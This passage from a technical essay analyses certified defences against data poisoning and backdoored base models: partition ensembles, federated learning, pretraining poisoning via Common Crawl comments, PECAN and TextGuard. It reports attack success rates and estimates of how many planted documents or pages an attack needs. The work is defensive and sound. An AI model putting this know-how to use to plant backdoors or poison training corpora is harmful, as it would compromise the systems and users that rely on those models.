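The distinction matters because short training, which may have protected this ensemble from poisoned preference data, also gives a voter less opportunity to lose a backdoor it already has. Short training could therefore leave the ensemble more exposed to a poisoned base model. Ghitu and Wicker's results don't bear on this, because all the voters in their test started from base models they had not tampered with.

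### Many clients that start from one poisoned model

Federated learning is a closer parallel to voters that start from a poisoned model. A central server sends a model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals, and each client trains it on its own private data. The server then averages the clients' new weights, and the process repeats. In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the starting model acquired a backdoor when the server trained it on 10,000 synthetic examples that a compromised language model had written or designed. All the clients then trained that model on clean data.

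In one setting there were 100 clients, and a random 15 took part in each of 50 rounds. For comparison, Li and colleagues started from a clean model and let one client poison its own data, which is roughly like poisoning one part of a partitioned dataset. They measured success as the share of triggered test examples that the final model assigned to the attacker's class:

| Task, 100 clients | No attack | One client poisons its data | Poisoned starting model |
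|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, data split evenly | 22.3% | 65.8% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews, data split unevenly | 11.0% | 63.7% | 99.5% |
| News topics, data split evenly | 1.2% | 7.5% | 93.8% |
| News topics, data split unevenly | 2.3% | 7.2% | 96.1% |

On small photographs, the backdoor's success rate was 74% to 79% with the poisoned start, compared with 6% to 11% with one malicious client. Success fell slightly over the rounds of clean training, but the backdoor remained. With only 10 clients, all active in every round, a single malicious client was as effective as the poisoned start because its weights made up a tenth of every average.

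Li and colleagues argue that this attack would evade defences that discard unusual updates, because every client trains honestly and none stands out, but they did not run those defences in this experiment. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, report that existing defences were inadequate against a related attack. With 100 clients and evenly split photographs, the related attack succeeded on 96.4% of triggered images, compared with 4.0% for the conventional attack. But the server also trained on the poisoned synthetic data in every round, which reinforced the backdoor, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

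*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which clients inherit a backdoor from a public dataset that they all use, even though their models have different architectures.

The parallel with a partition ensemble is incomplete. Averaging combines the clients' weights into one model and sends it back to them, so the clients repeatedly become identical again. Voters never exchange weights after they separate, and the vote combines only their answers. The models were also small classifiers with two to ten possible labels, where triggered answers automatically match. The experiments show that a backdoor in a shared starting point can survive clean training by many separate parties, but they don't show how many of 50 separately fine-tuned language models would vote for the backdoor's answer.

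### An experiment that would decide

The comparison of 5, 50 and 500 parts described earlier would measure how p changes with the amount of clean data. To find out which answer wins the vote, researchers would also need to record every voter's answer to every triggered question. They could start from Hu and colleagues' poisoned models and the matching clean ones, split one clean fine-tuning dataset into 50 parts, and train 50 voters from each model. They would then ask all the voters the same questions with and without the trigger.

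For each triggered question, let X be the number of votes for the attacker. If the voters are independent and the questions alike, the variance of X is $50p(1-p)$. If any two voters' answers have a correlation of ρ, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = 50\,p(1-p)\,(1 + 49\rho).$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost six times as large. The experiment would give p, ρ and the attacker's actual share of wins, and show how far we can trust the calculation that assumes independence.

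The test would need several poisoned pretraining runs, because Hu and colleagues' rates varied so much between seeds. It should include both a fixed command and gibberish, and compare voters that sample their replies with voters that always pick the most likely token. An otherwise identical test with poisoned fine-tuning data and a clean base model would show whether the ensemble handles the two attacks differently.

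Pretraining takes most of the computation. Hu and colleagues needed 2.2 days on eight high-end graphics processors for their smallest model and 4.5 days on sixteen for the largest. Fine-tuning takes much less. Ghitu and Wicker trained and ran 500 voters of about 1 billion parameters in under two hours on one processor. The number of questions does not need to be large. With 1,000 triggered questions and p = 0.3, the attacker would win about one question if the voters were independent and the questions alike, and about 300 if the voters were identical.

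## Counting pretraining data in the guarantee

A certificate can cover pretraining data if the developer counts how many voters each pretraining example can affect. The more voters an example can affect, the wider the vote gap has to be.

### When one item reaches several voters

Suppose that changing one item of training data can alter at most d voters. Then k changes can alter at most dk voters. By the same worst-case count as before, the winner stays ahead if

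$$V_1 - dk > V_2 + dk, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V_1 - V_2 \ge 2dk + 1.$$

With d = 1, this is the condition from Levine and Feizi's proof. With d = 2, the running example's vote of 44 to 6 withstands 9 changes instead of 18.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) deliberately let each example reach several voters and obtained larger guarantees in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. In the running example with d = 16, their method splits the data into 800 small parts instead of 50 and trains 800 voters, each on 16 of the parts. Each voter still sees about 2% of the data, and each example still reaches 2% of the voters. Counting alone gives no improvement, because 16 captured votes out of 800 do as much damage as one out of 50.

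The gain comes from checking how the 16 voters that share a part voted. Suppose 10 of them chose the winner, 4 the runner-up and 2 something else. An attacker who captures all 16 takes 10 votes from the winner and adds 12 to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by 22 instead of 32. The developer calculates this loss for every part and adds up the k largest. On CIFAR-10, with each example reaching 32 of 1,600 voters, the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 70%.

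A pretraining document reaches all 50 voters, so d = 50. Certifying against a single poisoned document takes a gap of 2 × 50 × 1 + 1 = 101, but with 50 voters the gap can't exceed 50. The certified radius for pretraining documents is therefore zero on every question, even when the vote is unanimous. Checking the actual votes doesn't help, because an attacker who may capture every voter can give the runner-up all 50 votes.

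A radius of zero means only that the vote-counting proof gives no protection. It doesn't imply that one document is enough for an attack, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were too few. The radius is also zero whenever one item can reach half of the voters, since d = 25 requires a gap of 51. To certify anything about pretraining data, the developer has to ensure that each document reaches fewer than half of the voters.

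### Several base models and two budgets

One way to do this is to fine-tune the voters from different base models. Suppose the developer trains S voters, starting S/m of them from each of m base models. The attacker can poison up to b of the base models in any way, including replacing their weights, and can make up to k changes to the fine-tuning data.

Each poisoned base model can alter the S/m voters that start from it, and each changed example can alter one more. A voter whose base model and part of the data are both unchanged gives the same answer as before. At most bS/m + k voters can therefore switch, and the winning answer is safe if

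$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2\left(\frac{bS}{m} + k\right) + 1.$$

No published source appears to state this condition in this form. It follows from the vote-gap proof, which works for any set of captured voters whose size the developer can bound.

Suppose the 50 voters in the running example start from 5 base models, with 10 voters sharing each. The table shows how many changes to the fine-tuning data are guaranteed not to change the answer, even when some base models are also poisoned.

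| Poisoned base models | Votes they can capture | Changes withstood, vote of 44 to 6 | Changes withstood, vote of 50 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | no guarantee | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

If the ensemble votes 44 to 6, one poisoned base model can reduce the lead to 34 to 16, and 8 changed fine-tuning examples can then reduce it to 26 to 24. Two poisoned base models can make the vote 24 to 26, which changes the answer even if no fine-tuning data is poisoned.

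Unlike the theorem for a single base model, this condition relates an ensemble with a poisoned base model to one without. With five base models and a vote of 44 to 6, the developer could unknowingly download one tampered model and the ensemble would still give the same answer as with a clean copy.

The proof requires each base model to be independent of the fine-tuning data, as before, and also of the other base models. If a developer trained one base model on a second base model's outputs, poisoning the second could alter both groups of voters. The ensemble's developer must also assign base models to voters without looking at the data she splits.

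She can tighten the count as Finite Aggregation does, by checking how each group voted. Suppose the 6 dissenting votes are spread out, so that four groups split 9 to 1 and the fifth splits 8 to 2. An attacker who captures two of the 9 to 1 groups moves only 18 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which already had the other two. The winner still leads 26 to 24, a result the simpler formula can't certify. If all 6 dissenting votes came from models fine-tuned from the same base, the other four groups would be unanimous, and capturing two of them would change the answer.

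Using different base models might narrow the 44 to 6 vote, because voters that start from different models probably agree less often. Models from different developers also usually divide text into different tokens, so their votes on the next token can't simply be added up. This isn't a problem if the voters choose from a fixed list, like the 150 software tools in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment.

### One data owner, one vote

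The condition treats a whole base model as the unit that an attacker corrupts. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) does the same with data owners, such as companies that want to train a shared model without showing one another their data. Owners can do this with secure multiparty computation, which uses cryptography to compute on their combined data while keeping it hidden from everyone involved. But this also hides any poisoned data. When 20 owners pooled their data this way, a single malicious owner could plant a backdoor that worked on every input containing the trigger.

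In SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data. The system discards any model with low accuracy on a validation set that all the owners contribute to, and the remaining models vote. A malicious owner can poison every example it holds, or submit a model with arbitrary weights, but it still has only one vote. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same if at most $\lceil g/2 \rceil - 1$ owners are corrupted, where $g$ is the vote gap. For a gap of 38 that is 18 owners, which matches the condition $2k + 1 \le 38$.

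In SafeNet, every voter has its own base model, so S/m = 1 and a poisoned base model can take no more votes from the winner than a poisoned example can. The usual partition ensemble has m = 1, so a single poisoned base model can control every vote.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe a variant that moves SafeNet towards the second case. Like Ghitu and Wicker, who froze layers, they save time by having all the owners start from one pretrained model and fine-tune only its last few layers. They report that the variant keeps the same robustness guarantees provided the pretrained model was "originally not tampered with", so the proof covers corrupted owners but not a corrupted starting network. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, each of 10 owners retrains only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The vote is right on 62.8% of test images, compared with 54.0% for a single owner's model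 and 65% for one model fine-tuned on the pooled data.

Narang and colleagues also let the attacker corrupt all of a supplier's data, because a limit on the number of poisoned examples means little if a supplier can poison every example it provides. Their method protects a useful behaviour only if more suppliers teach it than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

### How separate are separate base models?

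The two-budget condition is useful only if an attacker can't easily poison more than b base models. For weight tampering, b = 1 may be a reasonable guess when the five models come from five developers, because an attacker would have to alter each developer's published weights separately. But poisoned pretraining data could affect several models at once, because the developers may all have collected text from the same websites.

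Many pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven of the largest open pretraining datasets, including C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, all of which come from Common Crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Common Crawl also supplied most of the pretraining corpus for the Olmo 3 family of open language models.

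Each team filters the archive differently, but the resulting datasets can still overlap heavily. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares multilingual datasets and finds that FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text, while C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic. CulturaX and ArabicWeb24 share only 0.41 billion tokens, and a collection of academic PDFs has almost nothing in common with the other Arabic sources. So a developer who wants separate base models has to compare the contents of their training datasets as well as the names.

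### One campaign, several corpora

An attacker can poison several corpora that share no documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in website comment sections would reach a pretraining corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages archived by Common Crawl, found comment sections on 3.4% of them, and replaced comments in the stored copies with planted text. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

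At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents in the corpus. Suppose five teams each filter the same archive with different rules, and each keeps 0.13% of the targeted pages. The same campaign would place about 250 documents in each of the five corpora, even if no page passed more than one team's filters. All five base models could then carry the backdoor, which would make b equal to 5. Different filters protect the ensemble only if some of them are much stricter about the planted text. A filter that kept a tenth as many of the targeted pages would let in about 25 documents.

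The estimate relies on a single set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter the web differently. Some of the websites probably block automated comments in ways that don't show up in an archived page. Poisoned text can also reach the corpus without controlling the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one brand over another, with no trigger. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was only 2.6 points.

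Planted text has already reached Common Crawl. Some website owners who object to AI companies' use of their content run tools that feed crawlers useless or misleading pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving such pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Only 14 came from a service that writes false facts and faulty code for AI models to learn. The rest were meaningless text meant to waste a crawler's time, and one page of that kind had also entered FineWeb.

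None of this was a backdoor attack, and 14 documents is far fewer than 250. But the search covered only a few known addresses, so it gives a lower bound on the amount of planted text. Filtering may not remove much of that text. Zhang and colleagues ran the poisoning service's code through a published set of code filters, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They had manually checked a sample of the service's code and found errors in 66.5% of it. The filters test the form of the code, so they keep a properly laid out program even if it does the wrong thing.

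### Models that learn from other models

Two base models can also share a defect if one was trained on text the other generated. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages and train the new model on the result. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from planted text meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands kept their meaning. Rewriting may therefore protect against strange-looking triggers but leave false claims intact.

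Text written by a model can also carry a preference that readers can't detect. In their experiment with jokes and animals, Narang and colleagues used lists of numbers that a base model had generated while it had a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, leaving out any list that mentioned the animal. Models fine-tuned on the numbers could still pick up the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. This is only indirect evidence about separate base models, because the model that wrote the numbers and the models fine-tuned on them started from the same weights. A backdoor may also be less likely than a general preference to spread this way, since the prompts would have to contain the trigger.

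### Wrong answers in common

There is broader evidence that models from different companies resemble one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong, so that models weren't treated as similar just because both answered correctly.

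| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Leaderboard run by Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A developer who picks the five best base models would therefore tend to pick five that make similar mistakes.

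In one case, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A developer who counted them as two separate base models would still have had good reason to doubt the count. She could run the same test on her own candidates before building the ensemble, although two models could agree less than this and still share poisoned data.

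These results describe ordinary mistakes, so they don't measure how often models share a backdoor. Some of the agreement is probably because certain wrong options are more plausible than others. The agreement undermines theorems that assume independent errors, but it doesn't break the two-budget condition, which makes no assumption about how the voters' ordinary errors are related.

*SafeNet* has a separate theorem about accuracy, which assumes that the clean models err independently and that each is wrong at most a fraction p of the time. With m owners, the vote is then right with high probability if at most $m(1-2p)/(2(1-p))$ of them are corrupted. For 20 owners and an error rate of 20%, that allows 7 corrupted owners. If the clean models tend to choose the same wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues found for language models, the vote will be wrong more often than the theorem predicts.

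### Splitting the pretraining corpus

The most direct way to keep pretraining poison out of most voters is to apply Levine and Feizi's method to the pretraining corpus. The developer splits the documents into m parts and pretrains a separate base model on each. A guarantee that tolerates b poisoned base models then also tolerates b planted documents, because each document can poison at most one base model.

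To cover the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in every model that Souly and colleagues trained, the developer needs the answer to survive 250 poisoned base models. If each base model has one voter, d = 1 and the required gap is

$$2 \times 250 + 1 = 501.$$

A gap of 501 votes requires at least 501 separately pretrained models. With exactly 501, all of them have to agree, and if 250 then switch to the runner-up, the winner still leads 251 to 250.

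Starting more voters from each base model can't reduce this number. With S voters on m base models, 250 planted documents can capture 250S/m votes. Since the gap can't exceed S, the condition becomes

$$\frac{500\,S}{m} + 1 \le S,$$

which is impossible unless m is greater than 500. A poisoned base model brings all of its voters with it, so extra voters help the attacker as much as they help the developer.

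Ghitu and Wicker's 500 voters shared one base model, so their certificates covered hundreds of changed fine-tuning examples but no changed pretraining documents. If the corpus is instead split among 501 models with one voter each, a unanimous vote covers 250 pretraining documents but cannot cover even one poisoned fine-tuning example in addition. Covering 18 poisoned fine-tuning examples as well would take a vote gap of 537.

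The corpus also has to be split before any step that compares documents with one another. *Olmo 3* removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages from its web data, which reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If a developer does this before splitting the corpus, a planted page that closely resembles several others could change which of them are kept. That one page would then alter several parts, and d would no longer be 1. The developer can avoid this by splitting first and removing duplicates within each part. The same applies to a quality filter that learns from the whole corpus.

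The figure of 501 is high because the proof assumes that one planted document can take over a whole base model. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker needs more than 100 documents. If so, 250 documents could poison at most two parts of a split corpus, because three parts would take at least 303. Ten base models with five voters each would then be enough for the vote of 44 to 6. Even if two poisoned base models controlled 10 votes, the answer would withstand 8 changed fine-tuning examples.

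That would reduce the number of base models from 501 to 10, but the guarantee would no longer cover every attack. It would depend on a threshold that Souly and colleagues measured only for the gibberish backdoor, in models each trained on a full corpus. A more efficient attack, or a smaller corpus for each model, might lower the threshold. If 50 documents were enough to poison a base model, 250 could poison five of the ten and capture 25 votes, and the answer would no longer be safe.

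## Guarantees that do not depend on how the base model was trained

A developer with one base model can't certify anything about its pretraining data by counting votes, and very few developers could afford to pretrain 501 models. But a backdoor does harm only when an input contains the trigger, and the developer can study how the finished ensemble responds to inputs without knowing how the base model was trained. An input-side certificate proves that a particular finished model gives the same answer to an input after any edit within a stated bound, such as replacing any two words.

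### A proof about one finished model

Let M be the finished model and N(x) the set of all inputs that an attacker can make from x within the bound. The certificate states that

$$M(x') = M(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \in N(x).$$

An input-side certificate compares one model's answers to different inputs, rather than comparing models trained on different data as a poisoning certificate does. The input-side guarantee assumes nothing about where the weights came from, so its proof is as valid for a backdoored model as for a clean one.

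Suppose M has a backdoor triggered by one rare word, and N(x) contains every version of x with one word added or removed. M answers an ordinary question correctly, but adding the trigger changes the answer. The statement that M gives the same answer throughout N(x) is then false, so no sound method can prove it. The developer sees that the certificate is missing, even though the question contains no trigger and she doesn't know what the trigger is. A poisoning certificate could instead give her a radius of 21 for the attacker's answer. The check also works on a question that already contains the trigger, because N(x) includes the version without it.

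A missing certificate does not prove that there is a backdoor. Clean models also change their answers after small edits, and some proof methods fail to certify some answers that no small edit would change. Certified answers can also be wrong. For example, the belief-manipulation attack on pretraining data biases a model towards a product for every user, without a trigger. The model gives the same biased answer before and after an edit, so that answer can be certified.

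Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most common answer. A small edit to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the answer when the majority is clear. *CluCERT* (2025), which adapts the idea to large language models, describes the technique as independent of the model. The guarantee is statistical because the method estimates the majority from a sample.

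Liu and colleagues found that a pretrained encoder helps here too. On STL10, the average certified radius was 1.482 with a fine-tuned CLIP and 0.625 with a network trained from scratch, and each classified about 61% of images correctly. The radius is a distance between images, and the proof holds even if CLIP has a backdoor. But the radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, placing a white two-by-two-pixel patch on a mid-grey corner moves the image by $\sqrt{12 \times 0.5^2} \approx 1.73$, which is more than the average radius.

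### Checking every voter as well as the vote

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) combines input-side certificates with a partition ensemble by running an input-side check on every voter for each question. Let $N_1$ be the number of voters that pass the check and give the winning answer, $N_2$ the number that pass and give the runner-up answer, and $N_3$ the number that fail, whatever their answer.

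Suppose an attacker makes k changes to the training data and also edits the question. He can control at most k voters through the data and all $N_3$ of the failing voters through the edit. The winner keeps at least $N_1 - k$ votes, and a rival gets at most $N_2 + N_3 + k$. Leaving aside ties, the answer is safe if

$$N_1 - N_2 - N_3 \ge 2k + 1.$$

In the running example, the vote is 44 to 6. If 6 of the 44 voters fail the check and the rest pass, the lead is 38 − 6 − 6 = 26, and the certified radius falls from 18 to 12. If the lead is only large enough for k = 0, the certificate covers edits to the question but no poisoned training data. If there is no lead, PECAN reports that it can't certify the answer.

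With the base model B written explicitly, the guarantee is that $F(x'; D', B) = F(x; D, B)$ for every x′ in N(x) and every D′ within k changes of D. Both sides use the same B, so the protection against data changes is as limited as it was for a plain partition ensemble. The protection against input changes does cover a poisoned base model, because the check applies to the voters as they are, including anything they inherited from B.

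In the earlier example, the backdoor won the triggered vote by 47 to 3. Without the trigger, the vote is 44 to 6 for the ordinary answer, and a plain partition ensemble certifies that answer against 18 changes. Only 3 voters give the ordinary answer when the trigger is present. So if the trigger is among the edits in N(x), at least 41 of the 44 majority voters fail the check, and PECAN can't certify the ordinary answer.

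PECAN also detects the weaker backdoor that moved only 12 votes, which a plain vote on ordinary questions does not reveal. If all the other voters pass, the ordinary question gives $N_1 = 32$, $N_2 = 6$ and $N_3 = 12$. The lead is 14 and the radius is 6 instead of 18, so the developer would see the reduced protection without knowing the trigger.

### What PECAN did against a real backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a dataset for telling malware from harmless software, with 600,000 training examples of 2,351 features each. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the training data so that changing up to three features would make malware look harmless. The PECAN ensemble had 3,000 voters, and each certificate had to cover both the trigger and the poisoned examples. The table shows the results for triggered malware. For methods that can abstain, an attack counts as successful only if the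 method certifies the file as harmless.

| Method | Called harmless | Called malware | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.4% | 33.6% | never |
| Isolation Forest, the best of five uncertified defences | 36.3% | 63.7% | never |
| Partition ensemble with a poisoning certificate only | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| One network with an input-side certificate only | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| PECAN | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |
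| PECAN's voters with a plain vote and no certificates | 25.5% | 74.5% | never |

PECAN greatly reduced the attack's success, but mostly by abstaining. It abstained partly because of the size of the data guarantee. Poisoning 0.1% of the examples means modifying 600, which counts as 1,200 insertions and deletions. With two possible answers, at least 2,700 of the 3,000 voters must agree and pass the check to cover that many changes. A developer who worried only about triggers could set k = 0 and would need only 1,501.

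All these networks learned from EMBER alone, so the experiment does not test a shared pretrained model. The single network is the closest comparison, because it learned from the poisoned data and had only an input-side certificate. It classified 6.6% of triggered malware as harmless, and 5.8% of the same malware without triggers. A certificate on a triggered file also covers the original file, since the two differ by at most three features. The network would therefore have classified every file in that 6.6% as harmless without the trigger too. The trigger could not have caused these errors, though the poison may have made the network less accurate in general.

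PECAN is not ready for language models. Zhang and colleagues used networks with four fully connected layers because their checking method abstains more often on deeper and more complex ones. A stronger method took 42 minutes to check one small photograph against 100 larger image networks. Some stronger methods are complete, meaning they either prove the statement being checked or find an edit that breaks it. The developer could learn the trigger, or something close to it, from such an edit.

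### Giving each voter only some of the words

For text, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach that does not require analysing the network. It splits the words instead of the examples. A hash assigns each word to one of m groups, so the same word always goes to the same group. Voter j trains on the group j words of every training text and classifies a new text using only that text's group j words. The method sorts the words within each group, so their original order has no effect.

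A trigger of t words can appear in at most t groups, so it can change at most t votes, however many training texts the attacker has poisoned. The answer is safe if the vote gap is at least 2t + 1. This is a large advantage over splitting by example. In HSOL, a dataset of toxic and ordinary posts, 1% of the 5,823 training texts is 58 texts. An ensemble split by example would need more than 116 voters to withstand that many poisoned texts, and each voter would have very little data.

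Pei and colleagues gave every voter the architecture of BERT, a language model from Google. With 10% of the training texts poisoned and a one-word trigger, the certified accuracy was 36.2% for film reviews, 60.1% for HSOL and 75.0% for news topics. Splitting by example, with or without overlap, gave 0% on all three. On HSOL with seven groups, the guarantee weakened quickly as the trigger got longer:

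| Words in the trigger | Certified accuracy with TextGuard | Accuracy under attack without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0% |

Seven voters can't withstand a trigger of more than three words. More voters would help, but each would get less text, and the posts average only 14 words, so each of the seven already gets only about two.

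Pei and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons only training data, and they leave attacks on the model itself to future work. But the part of their argument about new texts doesn't depend on the base model. Suppose all seven voters inherit a backdoor that responds to one rare word. When a user submits a text containing that word, only one voter receives it, so the backdoor can change only one vote. The same is true if the base model responds to a thousand different trigger words and an attacker adds one of them to a text. The certified version of TextGuard therefore also limits the effect of short word triggers in a poisoned base model, although Pei and colleagues did not test this.

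The more accurate version from Pei and colleagues loses this protection because it splits the words only during training and gives every voter the whole new text in its original order. On 92.8% of HSOL texts, it withstood a one-word attack designed to defeat it, and on 76.8% it withstood a three-word attack. This version has no proof and relies on the observation that a classifier trained without the trigger will very probably be unaffected by it. If the base model is poisoned, every voter could have the backdoor and would receive the trigger.

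### Dropping words at random

Later methods run one model on many random fragments of the input and take a vote over its answers. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random and varies the deletion rate with the input. Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024), in *CROWD*, used smoothing to defend language models against backdoor attacks. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies prompts as safe or harmful from random subsets of their words and abstains when it can't certify the answer.

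The proof again counts what the attacker can reach. Suppose a text has n words, each fragment keeps s of them, and the attacker has replaced t words. The chance that a fragment contains none of the replaced words is

$$a = \binom{n-t}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Fragments without the replaced words are identical to fragments of the original text, so the model gives the same answers to them whether or not it has a backdoor. At most a share 1 − a of the votes can change. With two possible answers, the winner is safe if its share of the votes exceeds ½ + (1 − a). For a text of 20 words, this gives:

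| Words kept | Words replaced | Fragments without a replaced word | Share of votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0% | no certificate possible |
| 5 | 1 | 75% | over 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 55% | over 95% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% | no certificate possible |
| 2 | 3 | 72% | over 78% |
| 2 | 5 | 55% | over 95% |

Keeping fewer words extends the guarantee to longer triggers, but the model then has to classify the text from very little of it. The 2026 framework fine-tunes its model to classify these fragments and searches for the best number of words to keep.

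*AdaptDel* scores a certificate by how many texts it covers. This is a useful overall measure, but a developer worried about a backdoor needs to know whether the certificate covers the triggered text. A certificate can cover an enormous number of texts without covering any that have a whole sentence added.

The votes also take a great deal of computation, which *CluCERT* aims to reduce. Ghitu and Wicker needed 150 seconds per answer with 500 voters, and at that rate a vote over 1,000 fragments would take almost 42 hours.

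### Long triggers and triggers that belong in the request

All these proofs require a small trigger. An attacker who uses a whole sentence or a style of writing as the trigger changes more words than the certificate covers. Pei and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites each text in a particular grammatical form. With 10% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded against the more accurate version of their method on 33% to 44% of triggered texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 16% for an attack that inserts a single word.

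An input-side check may not distinguish a backdoored agent from a clean one when users need the trigger in their requests. Hu and colleagues' most effective backdoor responded to any file path containing a certain company's name. Suppose a user asks an agent to compress the files in a folder with such a path. The correct command contains the path, so replacing the path should change the command, and even a clean agent would fail the check. Dropping the path at random doesn't help either, because a fragment without it doesn't specify which files to compress.

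A weaker statement, like Ghitu and Wicker's validity, would avoid part of the problem. The developer could try to prove that no small edit to the request makes the agent download and run a script. A clean agent could pass, while a backdoored one would fail on any request with a path, since an edit could insert the company's name. But voting over fragments would prove this only for the result of the vote, not for the command the user needs, which the agent writes after reading the whole request.

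A choice from a short list is easier to protect. An agent that picks one of 150 tools may still pick the right one when a few words are missing, and it often needs the path only to fill in the details afterwards. The developer could certify the choice of tool this way, but the path that triggers the backdoor would still reach the model when it fills in those details.

### Two guarantees that need a sound encoder

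FCert classifies an image by comparing it with a few labelled examples, and its certificate covers only changes to those examples. In Ghitu and Wicker's description, it computes robust distances between feature vectors and bounds the effect of poisoned samples on them. This works when a few examples are bad and the encoder is sound. If the encoder has a backdoor, a trigger in the new image changes that image's feature vector, and its distances to all the examples change together. A triggered photograph of a cat could then lie close to all five examples of dogs. FCert would label it a dog and could certify that label against two poisoned examples per class. As with a partition ensemble, the certificate would not reveal this failure, because it compares different sets of examples under the same encoder.

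Differential privacy, which guards against leaks rather than attacks, has a similar gap. It limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any result of training. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on STL10 under a limit that lets one record raise a probability to at most about 2.7 times its value plus 0.00001. A linear classifier on CLIP's output reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for one on raw pixels and 14.2% for a network trained from scratch. Guessing would give 10%. The limit covers the 5,000 labelled images whatever weights CLIP has, but it does not protect people whose photographs were among CLIP's 400 million training images. Liu and colleagues assume that those images contain nothing sensitive and that no attacker tampered with them. However, a public image may show someone who never agreed to its use, and the classifier's privacy limit would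 not reveal such problems.

The table compares these guarantees with the earlier ones. A failure counts as visible if the developer can notice it from the certificates alone, without knowing the trigger.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | With a poisoned base model | Is a failure visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition ensemble with one base model | Changes to the fine-tuning data | True, but does not cover the poisoned base | No, the attacker's answer can have a large radius |
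| Partition ensemble with several base models | Changes to the fine-tuning data and the number of poisoned base models | Covers the poisoned base models up to the stated number | No, if more base models are poisoned than the developer assumed |
| Input-side certificate for one model | Edits to the input | Covers triggers within the bound | Yes, the certificate is missing, though clean models can fail too |
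| PECAN | Edits to the input and changes to the training data | Covers triggers within the bound, and data changes for that base only | Yes, the radius shrinks or the certificate is missing |
| TextGuard, certified version | Number of words in the trigger | Covers short word triggers | Yes, if the vote is too close to certify even one word |
| TextGuard, more accurate version | Nothing, because it has no proof | Every voter can inherit the backdoor and see the trigger | No |
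| FCert | Changes to the labelled examples | True, but does not cover the poisoned encoder | No, the wrong label can be certified |
| Differential privacy with public pretraining | Influence of each private training record | True for the private records, with no protection for the pretraining data | No |

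## What evidence can support the assumption of a clean base model

Input-side certificates cover only small triggers, so a developer who starts every voter from one base model must still assume that the model has no backdoor relevant to her task. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) describes three kinds of attacker who could make that assumption false. A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor in its own model. A third party can fine-tune a clean model to add a backdoor and upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face. A data supplier can slip poisoned examples into an honest provider's pretraining data. Evidence that rules out one of these attackers may not help rule out another.

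### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same checksum. If the checksum of the developer's copy matches the one the publisher announced, the developer has the published file.

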